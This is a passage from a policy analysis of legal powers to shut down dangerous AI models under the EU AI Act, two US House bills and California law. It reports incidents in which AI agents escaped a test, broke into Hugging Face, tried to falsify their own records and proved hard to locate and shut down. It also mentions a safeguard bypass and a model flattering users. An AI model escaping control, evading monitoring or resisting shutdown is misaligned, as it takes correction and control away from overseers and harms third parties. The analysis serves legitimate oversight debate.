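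A fine of 3% equals about eleven days of turnover. That is enough to make a company respond to the Commission's requests, but a developer that expected to earn much more from keeping a model on sale might risk it. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. A developer could therefore still be fined after an emergency has ended, but the threat does not add pressure each day, because Article 101 provides no daily penalties for model developers.

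### Products built on the developer's own model

Daily penalties do exist for some AI products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, put the AI Office in charge of most products that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude app. The AI Office can order the company to withdraw or recall one of these products, and can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day that it disobeys. On annual turnover of $47 billion, the maximum would be about $6.4 million a day.

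Before ordering a withdrawal, the AI Office must notify the national authority for each market concerned. It can also inspect the company's premises and seal them, with police help if necessary, but only in the EU and only for as long as the inspection requires. Sealing is a way to preserve evidence and does not authorise officials to shut down a data centre.

The Commission has stronger powers over the app than over the model inside it, but the AI Act imposes fewer duties on an ordinary chatbot than on a frontier model. The app must comply with the Act's bans and tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The heavier requirements apply only if it counts as high-risk. If the fault lies in the model, the Commission will probably need to use its powers over both the app and the model, because businesses that use the model in their own products would otherwise keep running it.

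### The separate rules for high-risk systems

The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on what people use it for. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, decide who receives welfare benefits or act as safety parts in certain products. Even a simple program can therefore be high-risk, while power alone does not put a frontier model in this category.

Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to give human overseers a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a safe halt. Perez objects that such a rule leaves the hard questions open, including who may press the button, what counts as a safe state and who is responsible if nobody presses it. A safe halt is much harder to picture for an agent that has already sent half of a company's payments than for a factory machine.

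Article 26 covers organisations that use an AI system, such as hospitals and employers. If an organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend that use and inform both the supplier and the authorities. Unlike almost everything else in the Act, this duty falls on someone close to the danger who can act without waiting for a regulator, but the suspension stops only that organisation's use.

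National authorities can stop a system across a whole country. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within fifteen working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its national market. Under Article 80, the authority can also challenge a company that has wrongly classified its system as not high-risk. If another country or the Commission objects to a national measure, the Commission has up to six months under Article 81 to decide whether the measure was justified. If it was, the other member states must also act against the system.

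Under Article 82, the authority can require a company to remove the risk from a high-risk system that is dangerous even though it complies with every rule. A similar provision would improve the emergency order for general-purpose models.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The amending law postponed Articles 14 and 26 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities in time. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. National authorities can already restrict systems, but they will have few high-risk duties to enforce until December 2027.

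### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. By May 2026, when Mythos was causing alarm, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without gaining access to the model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that a spokesman avoided saying whether the Commission had asked for access. OpenAI had offered access to its cyber model voluntarily.

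The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how the Commission first used them on 29 August, when it sent two sets of information requests. One set covered model security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The other, larger set went to more than thirty companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data, so much of the Commission's early work had little to do with dangerous models.

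In September, after the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, a Commission spokesman said it was high time that developers got their most advanced models under control. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the technology site Heise, adds that the Commission was building secure test environments to examine models itself. The right to demand a model's weights is of little use without a safe place to run them and people who know what to look for. The amending law requires the AI Office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

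The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, convened the scientific panel on 9 October. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office had sent Anthropic and OpenAI questions on the panel's advice. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes Virkkunen as saying that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

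The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and had their replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. It asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European organisations and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was studying the answers. It had not imposed any fines or announced any request to restrict or recall a model.

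This is a slow start compared with the American order against Fable 5, which took about a day. But the incidents ended before the Commission had powers to use, so its record does not show how fast it would act against a model that was still causing harm.

The companies' best defence is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico quotes an unnamed Commission official as saying that the Act does not apply during testing, but starts to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. That is a broad reading of the law, because nobody has offered the escaped model for sale there. A safer argument would be that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks arising from a model's development, and that this duty covers the models they already sell in Europe. One of those, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the attack on Hugging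 Face.

A recall would not have helped against the unreleased prototype that did most of the damage, because the prototype had no customers. An order to stop the test would have helped, but the Act's powers of withdrawal and recall do not clearly extend to a test on a company's own servers.

### What a recall means for a model hosted in the United States

Customers of a hosted model have nothing to return if it is recalled. The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems, where a recall includes disabling a product that customers already have. The closest guide for models is the Act's definition of making a model available on the market, which means supplying it for use in the EU in the course of business. A recall of Claude would therefore most likely require Anthropic to end access for European customers and ensure that cloud companies stopped selling it to them.

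That would be easier than complying with the American order in June, which depended on nationality. Developers usually know a customer's billing location, and they can block connections from European IP addresses. Some users would disguise their location, but most businesses would not risk it.

The model would keep running for users outside the EU. The Commission cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Virginia or order an American court to shut it down. It could demand remote access to the weights there and fine the developer for refusing, but the developer would still control the servers.

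The EU has some influence outside its borders. The fine is a share of worldwide turnover, and a company with European offices and customers would find it hard to avoid paying. The Act also covers AI systems run abroad if people use their output in the EU, so a foreign business could not simply put the recalled model in its own product and sell the results to Europeans. If nothing else removes a serious risk from a developer's own app, the AI Office can also use product safety law to require internet companies to restrict access to it, although people have been able to get around national blocks of this kind.

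Commercial pressure might achieve more than any of these powers. A developer that repairs a fault to satisfy the Commission has little reason to keep selling the faulty version elsewhere. But a developer could instead suspend European sales and leave the model unchanged for other customers. President Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a developer that resisted might expect support from the US government.

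Closing the European market to a model also does little against an agent that attacks from abroad. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need European customers. If similar agents attacked a hospital in Lyon from servers in the United States, the Commission could block European users' access to the model, but the attack would continue. To stop it, the Commission would need the developer, the cloud company or the American government to act.

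## The AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress

If AI agents running on American servers attacked a hospital in Europe, the US government would be better placed than the European Commission to order them shut down. But in 2026 it had to rely on laws that Congress had written for other purposes. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain incidents. A rival bill introduced the same day, the FRONTIER Act, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce and override some state laws on AI.

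### Which companies the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to companies that operate a "covered technology" or a product containing one, offer the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A covered technology is an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. Companies that offer such a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

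A cloud company that earned enough by renting out another firm's model would also meet these conditions, so an order could cover the copies on its servers.

The revenue condition counts past revenue, which could be a problem for new models. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. Anthropic would probably qualify through its older models, and a qualifying company must keep the ability to shut down any covered technology it has. But a new company with one very capable model could escape the law for its first year. The Secretary could close this gap when updating the two definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

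The Act may not cover open-weight models, because publishing weights for download is not clearly a "hosted service" or anything like one. However, the Secretary must consider how companies release weights when updating the definitions. If the rules did cover these models, no developer could comply, so the rules would in effect ban large companies from publishing their weights.

### What a company must be able to do

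The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks. Within 90 days of enactment, CISA would have to issue rules requiring each company to maintain the ability to:

- stop the model from answering requests;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, or patterns of use, that the company or the Secretary considers risky;
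- shut the system down.

When writing the rules, CISA must also consider requiring a graduated set of measures. The bill calls these "deployment corrections", a term that O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023. A company might begin by slowing the model down or disabling one ability, then suspend the model, and shut it down only if necessary. It might also move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. CISA must also account for the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, such as power or water supplies.

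OpenAI's ten-day search for every running version of its prototype is the best argument for this part of the bill. If the company had been required to maintain the ability to shut the prototype down, it might have learned earlier that it couldn't quickly find every version, particularly if it also had to rehearse a shutdown. The bill does not mention rehearsals, but CISA could try to add them in the rules.

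### What allows the government to give an order

The Secretary may issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
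- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing its own safety restrictions and gaining access to its own weights without permission.

A company must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count as covered incidents.

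Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company must then preserve the model's weights and its records of what the system did, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. CISA checks compliance through audits or inspections. As Anadolu explains, officials would get no switch of their own and no direct access to the company's servers, so the company would have to carry out the order itself.

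Preserving the weights and records would help investigators work out what caused an incident. But CISA would have to judge the incident before studying this evidence, and the bill gives it no extra money or staff to make that judgment.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order within 60 days.

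The bill does not say how a model returns to service. An order has no expiry date and does not have to state what the developer must fix. A developer that repaired the fault after a week would have missed the deadline for reconsideration, and would have to persuade the Secretary informally or go to court. The aviation regulator's conditions for returning the Boeing 737 MAX to service would have been a good example to follow.

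### How the bill would apply to the Hugging Face breach

The bill was introduced two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the breach at Hugging Face, but it probably would not have covered that breach because OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test at the time. Much of what the agents did, such as trying to falsify their own records, does resemble the incidents the bill lists.

A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", which the agents had left by the time they reached Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could answer that the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to a further obstacle. The bill covers systems offered to others, and OpenAI had never released the prototype. This obstacle is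 less certain, because OpenAI's other products would bring it under the bill, and its duty to maintain a shutdown ability might then include the prototype.

Even without the exemption, the government might have learned of the problem too late. If the network scanning that OpenAI traced to the test on 27 June had counted as a covered incident, the report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the main attack. If OpenAI became aware of an incident only on 20 July, when investigators found the stolen credentials, the report would have been due on 4 August, six days after the company shut down the last version it had overlooked.

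The bill's drafting date is 13 July, before either company had said anything publicly, which may explain why it fits the breach so poorly. An amendment could fix the problem by ending the exemption as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test, and by shortening the deadline for reports.

### How it would apply to Fable 5

There is no public evidence that the bypass Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 harmed anyone. The researchers were testing the model, and it did what its users asked. It did not resist a shutdown, hide from monitoring or adopt a goal of its own. A bypass like this would most likely not have met any of the four conditions for an order.

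Officials could have argued that helping with an attack went against Anthropic's instructions in a "high-stakes context", which is one of the bill's examples of lost control. But if that counted as a covered incident, nearly every frontier model would already have had one, because people keep finding ways around safeguards. Under a more natural reading of the bill, the Secretary would have had to wait until somebody used the bypass to do serious damage.

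The sponsors' publicity suggests a broader power than the bill's text, under which a system's ability to cause harm is not enough to justify an order. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes orders against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", and Lieu cited the hacking abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as evidence that the law had fallen behind.

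The bill would not have protected Anthropic from the June order either. It leaves other federal powers unchanged, so the Commerce Department could still have used export law.

### Whether the penalties are large enough

A company would face a penalty of up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026 was $47 billion, or about $129 million a day, so the top penalty would equal about 16% of the company's daily revenue.

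That figure covers the whole company, while an order might stop only one model. If the model brought in less than 16% of Anthropic's revenue, the maximum daily penalty would exceed what the company earned by keeping it running. A company that had only just reached the $500 million threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, and the maximum penalty would be nearly fifteen times that. The largest developers would therefore find it easiest to pay the penalty and keep the system running. For Anthropic, the total US penalty would exceed the EU's maximum fine of $1.41 billion after about 70 days.

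The Secretary can impose a penalty only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and the emergency may be over by then. The Secretary can act faster by referring the case to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court to enforce the order. A company that ignored the court could be held in contempt, which is a more serious threat than a daily penalty it can afford.

### The case for the bill and the objections

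In Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down systems that have gone rogue. Moran says AI should keep advancing as long as people can control it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says no law guarantees that the most powerful models can be switched off when they malfunction.

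Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, the think tank that criticised the Fable 5 order, thinks officials are more likely to misuse the power than to stop a cyberattack with it. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls a government kill switch over any communications technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if abused, and raises First Amendment concerns. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because people feared it would threaten free speech and create a single point of failure, according to the magazine.

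The government could misuse the bill's powers. A federal judge has already found that it unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its opinions. But the bill has safeguards that the June order lacked, including a list of incidents, a proportionality requirement, a report to Congress and a set procedure for going to court. A developer might reasonably prefer the bill to another order improvised by letter.

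However, the safeguards depend heavily on the list of incidents, which is vague. Three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. For example, OpenAI did not intend GPT-4o to flatter its users, so a hostile official could claim that the model had pursued an unintended goal. Proportionality should rule out a shutdown here, but the official could still order something milder. Roll Call reported that CISA would decide which incidents the bill covers, but the bill's text lets the agency update only the definitions of companies and technologies. Congress itself would have to tighten the list, for example by requiring actual harm or a serious risk of it in every case.

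Thierer also predicts a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet only the legal minimum instead of competing to be safer. That can happen with any minimum standard. But competition had already led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, and few customers choose a model because it is easy to switch off, so a legal minimum is more likely to help than to hurt, provided CISA keeps it up to date.

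He is right that American law does not govern Chinese systems, which limits what the bill can achieve. The argument that the bill would hold back American companies is weaker. Large developers of hosted models can already cut off access, and the revenue threshold exempts small firms. A long or mistaken shutdown would cost the large developers much more than maintaining the switch.

A shutdown could also hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident, such as patients at a hospital that uses the model to sort urgent cases. Switching to an earlier version would help only if that version doesn't have the same fault. The bill requires the company to tell users about an order "to the extent practicable", but it does not provide compensation or guarantee notice before the system stops. Customers who cannot tolerate an interruption would still need their own backup.

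### How the FRONTIER Act differs

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) is a House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It mainly covers safety plans, outside reviews and incident reports for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but it also contains an emergency power.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
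|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| When | After a covered incident | When a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Training and internal use | Doubtful | Covered |
| How long an order lasts | No limit | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Penalty for defiance | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if wilful |
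| State AI laws | Left in place | Overridden on three subjects |

The FRONTIER Act lets the government act before anyone is hurt, but only if there is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants officials to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

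Its process for returning a model to service is much better. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. The developer can apply at any time and gets an answer within 14 days. The Secretary also has to justify the order at an early hearing. But developers cannot normally challenge the first order in court until a final order replaces it, unless they claim that the law is unconstitutional.

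The FRONTIER Act could have applied to OpenAI's internal test, though officials would have struggled to show a risk on that scale. Its reporting rule might have been more useful. If OpenAI had recognised the events of 27 June as a loss of control, it would have had to report them by 30 June, eleven days before the main attack. For Fable 5, the dispute would have been over whether the model offered help with cyber weapons that was "not publicly available", so Anthropic's evidence that other models could find the same flaws would have been legally relevant.

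The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could not send another letter like the one it sent in June on that ground, although it might try citing another reason. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a developer could argue that an order from Homeland Security was unenforceable, because H.R. 9917 does not mention the FRONTIER Act's process. Congress would need to decide which department was in charge.

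### What would happen to state laws

Congress can override state laws on a subject, which lawyers call preemption. The AI Kill Switch Act overrides only state freedom-of-information laws, to keep what companies submit confidential. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: publishing safety information, undergoing outside audits and reporting incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the state laws the FRONTIER Act is aimed at.

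States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal incident reports and sue developers that failed to send them. Emergency shutdowns are not among the three areas, so a state power to order them, like the one California is planning, would probably survive. But the state could not require its own incident reports to help it decide when to act.

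As introduced, the override covers more companies than the federal duties do. It protects anyone who builds an AI model, whereas the duties apply only above the computing threshold, which officials may raise but not lower. The override would also take effect too early, because states would lose their powers as soon as the bill became law, while Commerce would have 180 days to set up incident reporting and developers would have at least a year to publish their safety plans.

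The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defends the override as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), similarly argues that inconsistent rules are hardest on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the association's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, based on the association's own assumptions, so the estimate is poor evidence for an override limited to catastrophic risk.

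The main objection to overriding state laws is that federal rules would become a maximum instead of a minimum. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the AI Kill Switch Act, told Roll Call (2026) that overriding state laws would be a "generational mistake". He was criticising a June draft that would have overridden them for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said at the debate Keith covered that three years is "a lifetime in AI". That objection applies even more strongly to the FRONTIER Act as introduced, because its override has no end date.

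One national system for incident reports would be sensible, since a developer handling an emergency should not have to fill in several different forms, but this does not justify forbidding stricter state rules on other matters. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the override so that stricter state laws would remain in force. She had not published the new text by the end of the month.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

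At the end of November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended on 3 January 2027, and told Bloomberg Government that this "can be done in a lame duck session", the weeks between an election and the start of the next Congress. He had gained influence since July because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November. Moran became a co-leader of a new bipartisan AI safety caucus.

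The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. But Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes and that she might go ahead without him. Lieu was drafting his own bill, which would cover testing and audits and let states set stricter rules.

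Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will control them from January, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. Trump has resisted measures that he thinks could hold the industry back, so a bill will probably need either his support or many Republican votes. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on which core ideas to include in a final law or whether it should override state rules. If H.R. 9917 does not pass by 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

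## California's lawsuit against OpenAI and its plan for emergency shutdowns

State law already lets California's attorney general sue a company over a dangerous practice without waiting for Congress to act. On 16 November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over attacks by its AI agents, but he has to persuade a judge before OpenAI has to stop anything. Two days later Governor Gavin Newsom released a plan that would let state officials order a developer to shut a model down immediately and defend the order in court afterwards, though this would require a new law.

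### The case against OpenAI

Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The other is public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river. Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

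His office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports his allegation that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 of those incidents by the time he sued. A loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack, and no court has tested the allegation. If it is true, the state learned of more than 50 incidents that OpenAI had not made public, and did so without relying on any law written for AI.

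OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS News in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified. He has a point, since Anthropic's models also breached outside organisations during tests. In September Bonta had said his office was examining both companies, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But a company can't usually defend an unsafe practice by showing that its competitors do the same.

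Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and use secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, or about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue. Courts sometimes count more violations than this. Johnson & Johnson had to pay California about $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants because the courts counted misleading marketing materials separately.

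The orders California requested matter more than the money, but they mainly concern how OpenAI tests its models. The reported demands do not include taking ChatGPT offline. In June, the Florida Attorney General had also asked a court to stop some of OpenAI's practices and end an alleged public nuisance, and had tried to hold Sam Altman personally liable. No judge had ruled on either claim in the California case when the press reported the filing.

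### What a judge must find before trial

A nuisance case can take many years. California's best-known one, over lead paint in older homes, began in 2000 and ended in a settlement in 2019. To stop something sooner, Bonta would have to ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case is pending.

A California judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction weighs how likely the state is to win at trial, and whether the public would suffer more without the order than the company would with it. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the state's supreme court held that if a law specifically allows injunctions and the public authority seeking one will probably win, judges should presume that the harm to the public is greater. The company can overcome this presumption by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, as a developer about to lose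 its main product probably could. The judge then has to compare the actual harms.

The judge also needs evidence that the harm is likely to recur, because an injunction is meant to prevent future harm, not to punish. OpenAI can argue that it has improved its safeguards since July. The 20 September incident is important to the state's case because it happened after OpenAI had tightened its security. Bonta alleges that OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes but that the training run continued for another two hours, until human reviewers intervened.

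Most of the delay comes from giving both sides a fair chance to argue. A party seeking an injunction must normally give at least sixteen court days' notice, or about three weeks. Each side submits sworn expert statements, and a judge with no technical training has to decide which expert is right about a model that only the developer has fully examined. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, usually followed by a full hearing within fifteen days. But the state still needs evidence of a specific and imminent danger, and most of that evidence would be in the developer's records.

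California's 2020 case against Uber and Lyft gives an idea of how fast such a lawsuit is likely to move. On 5 May, the attorney general and three cities sued the companies in the same court, under the same Unfair Competition Law, for treating their drivers as contractors. A judge granted a preliminary injunction on 10 August. An appeals court paused the order, then upheld it on 22 October. Twelve days later, before the companies had reclassified any drivers, voters changed the law the injunction was based on.

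The wording of an order could also affect how soon it applies. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires a company to do something new, but usually not one that only forbids conduct. An order to build a better monitoring system might therefore have to wait for the appeal, while an order to stop testing on machines connected to the internet could apply immediately. If a model were doing harm, the state would do better to ask for an order that only forbids conduct.

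### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to delete models, not just stop using them. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition, which it sold to businesses. The FTC accused it of misleading customers about the technology and of keeping photos from people who had closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models it had developed with customers' pictures.

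The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters in hundreds of its shops, and the system often mistook innocent customers for shoplifters. A settlement announced in December 2023 and made final in 2024 barred Rite Aid from using such systems for surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and tell other firms that held the images or algorithms to do the same.

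Neither case was an emergency stop; Rite Aid had switched its system off in 2020, more than three years before the settlement. Both companies settled, so neither case tested whether the FTC could have forced them to delete anything. The FTC objected to how the companies had obtained or used people's images, so the orders are an uncertain precedent for a model that is dangerous because it is good at hacking.

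Deletion is also very hard to verify, because an inspector can watch a company erase a file but cannot prove that no other copy exists. The weights of even a very large model fit on a few hard drives, and companies routinely make backups. A search for identical files would miss a slightly altered version or a smaller model trained on the original's answers. In July OpenAI needed ten days to find every running version of its own prototype, even though it wanted to find them. The FTC had Everalbum confirm the deletion in a written statement. Such a statement works mainly because a company that lies risks being caught later.

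Deleting a model's weights early could also destroy evidence. An investigator may need the weights to find out why the model attacked somebody, and the developer may need them to show that it didn't. While a case is pending, a judge would do better to order the developer to take the model offline and store the weights securely under outside supervision.

### The shutdown duty that Newsom vetoed

California nearly had a shutdown law two years earlier. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, it would have required developers to build in a shutdown capability before training and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

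The bill called this capability a "full shutdown". A developer would have had to be able to promptly stop training the model, and stop running the model and any modified versions under its control. The definition did not cover copies that other people controlled, because a company that had published its weights could not shut those down. Cloud companies would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model. No state official could have ordered a shutdown directly, so the attorney general would have had to go to court.

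Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* quotes him as calling it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public". In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that regulating only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

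These are reasonable objections to a threshold, but not to the shutdown duty itself. Newsom also set them aside a year later when he signed SB 53, which still applies mainly to the largest models and richest developers but requires much less of them than the earlier bill would have.

### What SB 53 requires companies to report

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It does not give officials the power to halt a model or require developers to be able to halt one.

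The law defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only under certain conditions. Hundreds of agents could therefore break into another company without clearly creating a duty to report. This may help explain why Bonta turned to consumer protection and nuisance law after the Hugging Face attack.

Other states have also chosen disclosure over shutdowns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. Neither law appears to let state officials order the shutdown of a running model.

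### The plan of November 2026

Newsom returned to the issue of emergency shutdowns after the summer's hacking incidents. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to report on several possible changes to the law. These included a "kill switch" for frontier models, which outside organisations would test regularly, and a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report. The order imposed no duty on developers.

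The agency delivered an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, by the deadline. It consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI regulation.

Under the plan's main power, state officials could order the immediate shutdown of an AI model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu news agency. The developer would have the first responsibility to contain the problem. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, reports that the state could use its power when a company refused to act.

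Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. They might only need to suspend training, disconnect a group of agents from the internet or block one type of request. Under this rule, the first response to a bypass like the one in Fable 5 might have been a new filter, which is what ended that dispute.

A developer could challenge the order and ask a judge to suspend it, but the model would stay off in the meantime. This is the biggest change from Bonta's lawsuit, in which OpenAI can carry on while the state tries to convince a judge. Keeping the model off makes sense when an agent can do its damage in a weekend, but it also makes a mistaken order more harmful, so the legislature should require a hearing within days.

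The Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate after each order and update its safety guidance. It would be useful to require officials to state in the order what the developer must fix, as the FRONTIER Act would, because "the danger has passed" is a vague condition for a company that has repaired a fault and wants its customers back.

### Evidence, tests and copies elsewhere

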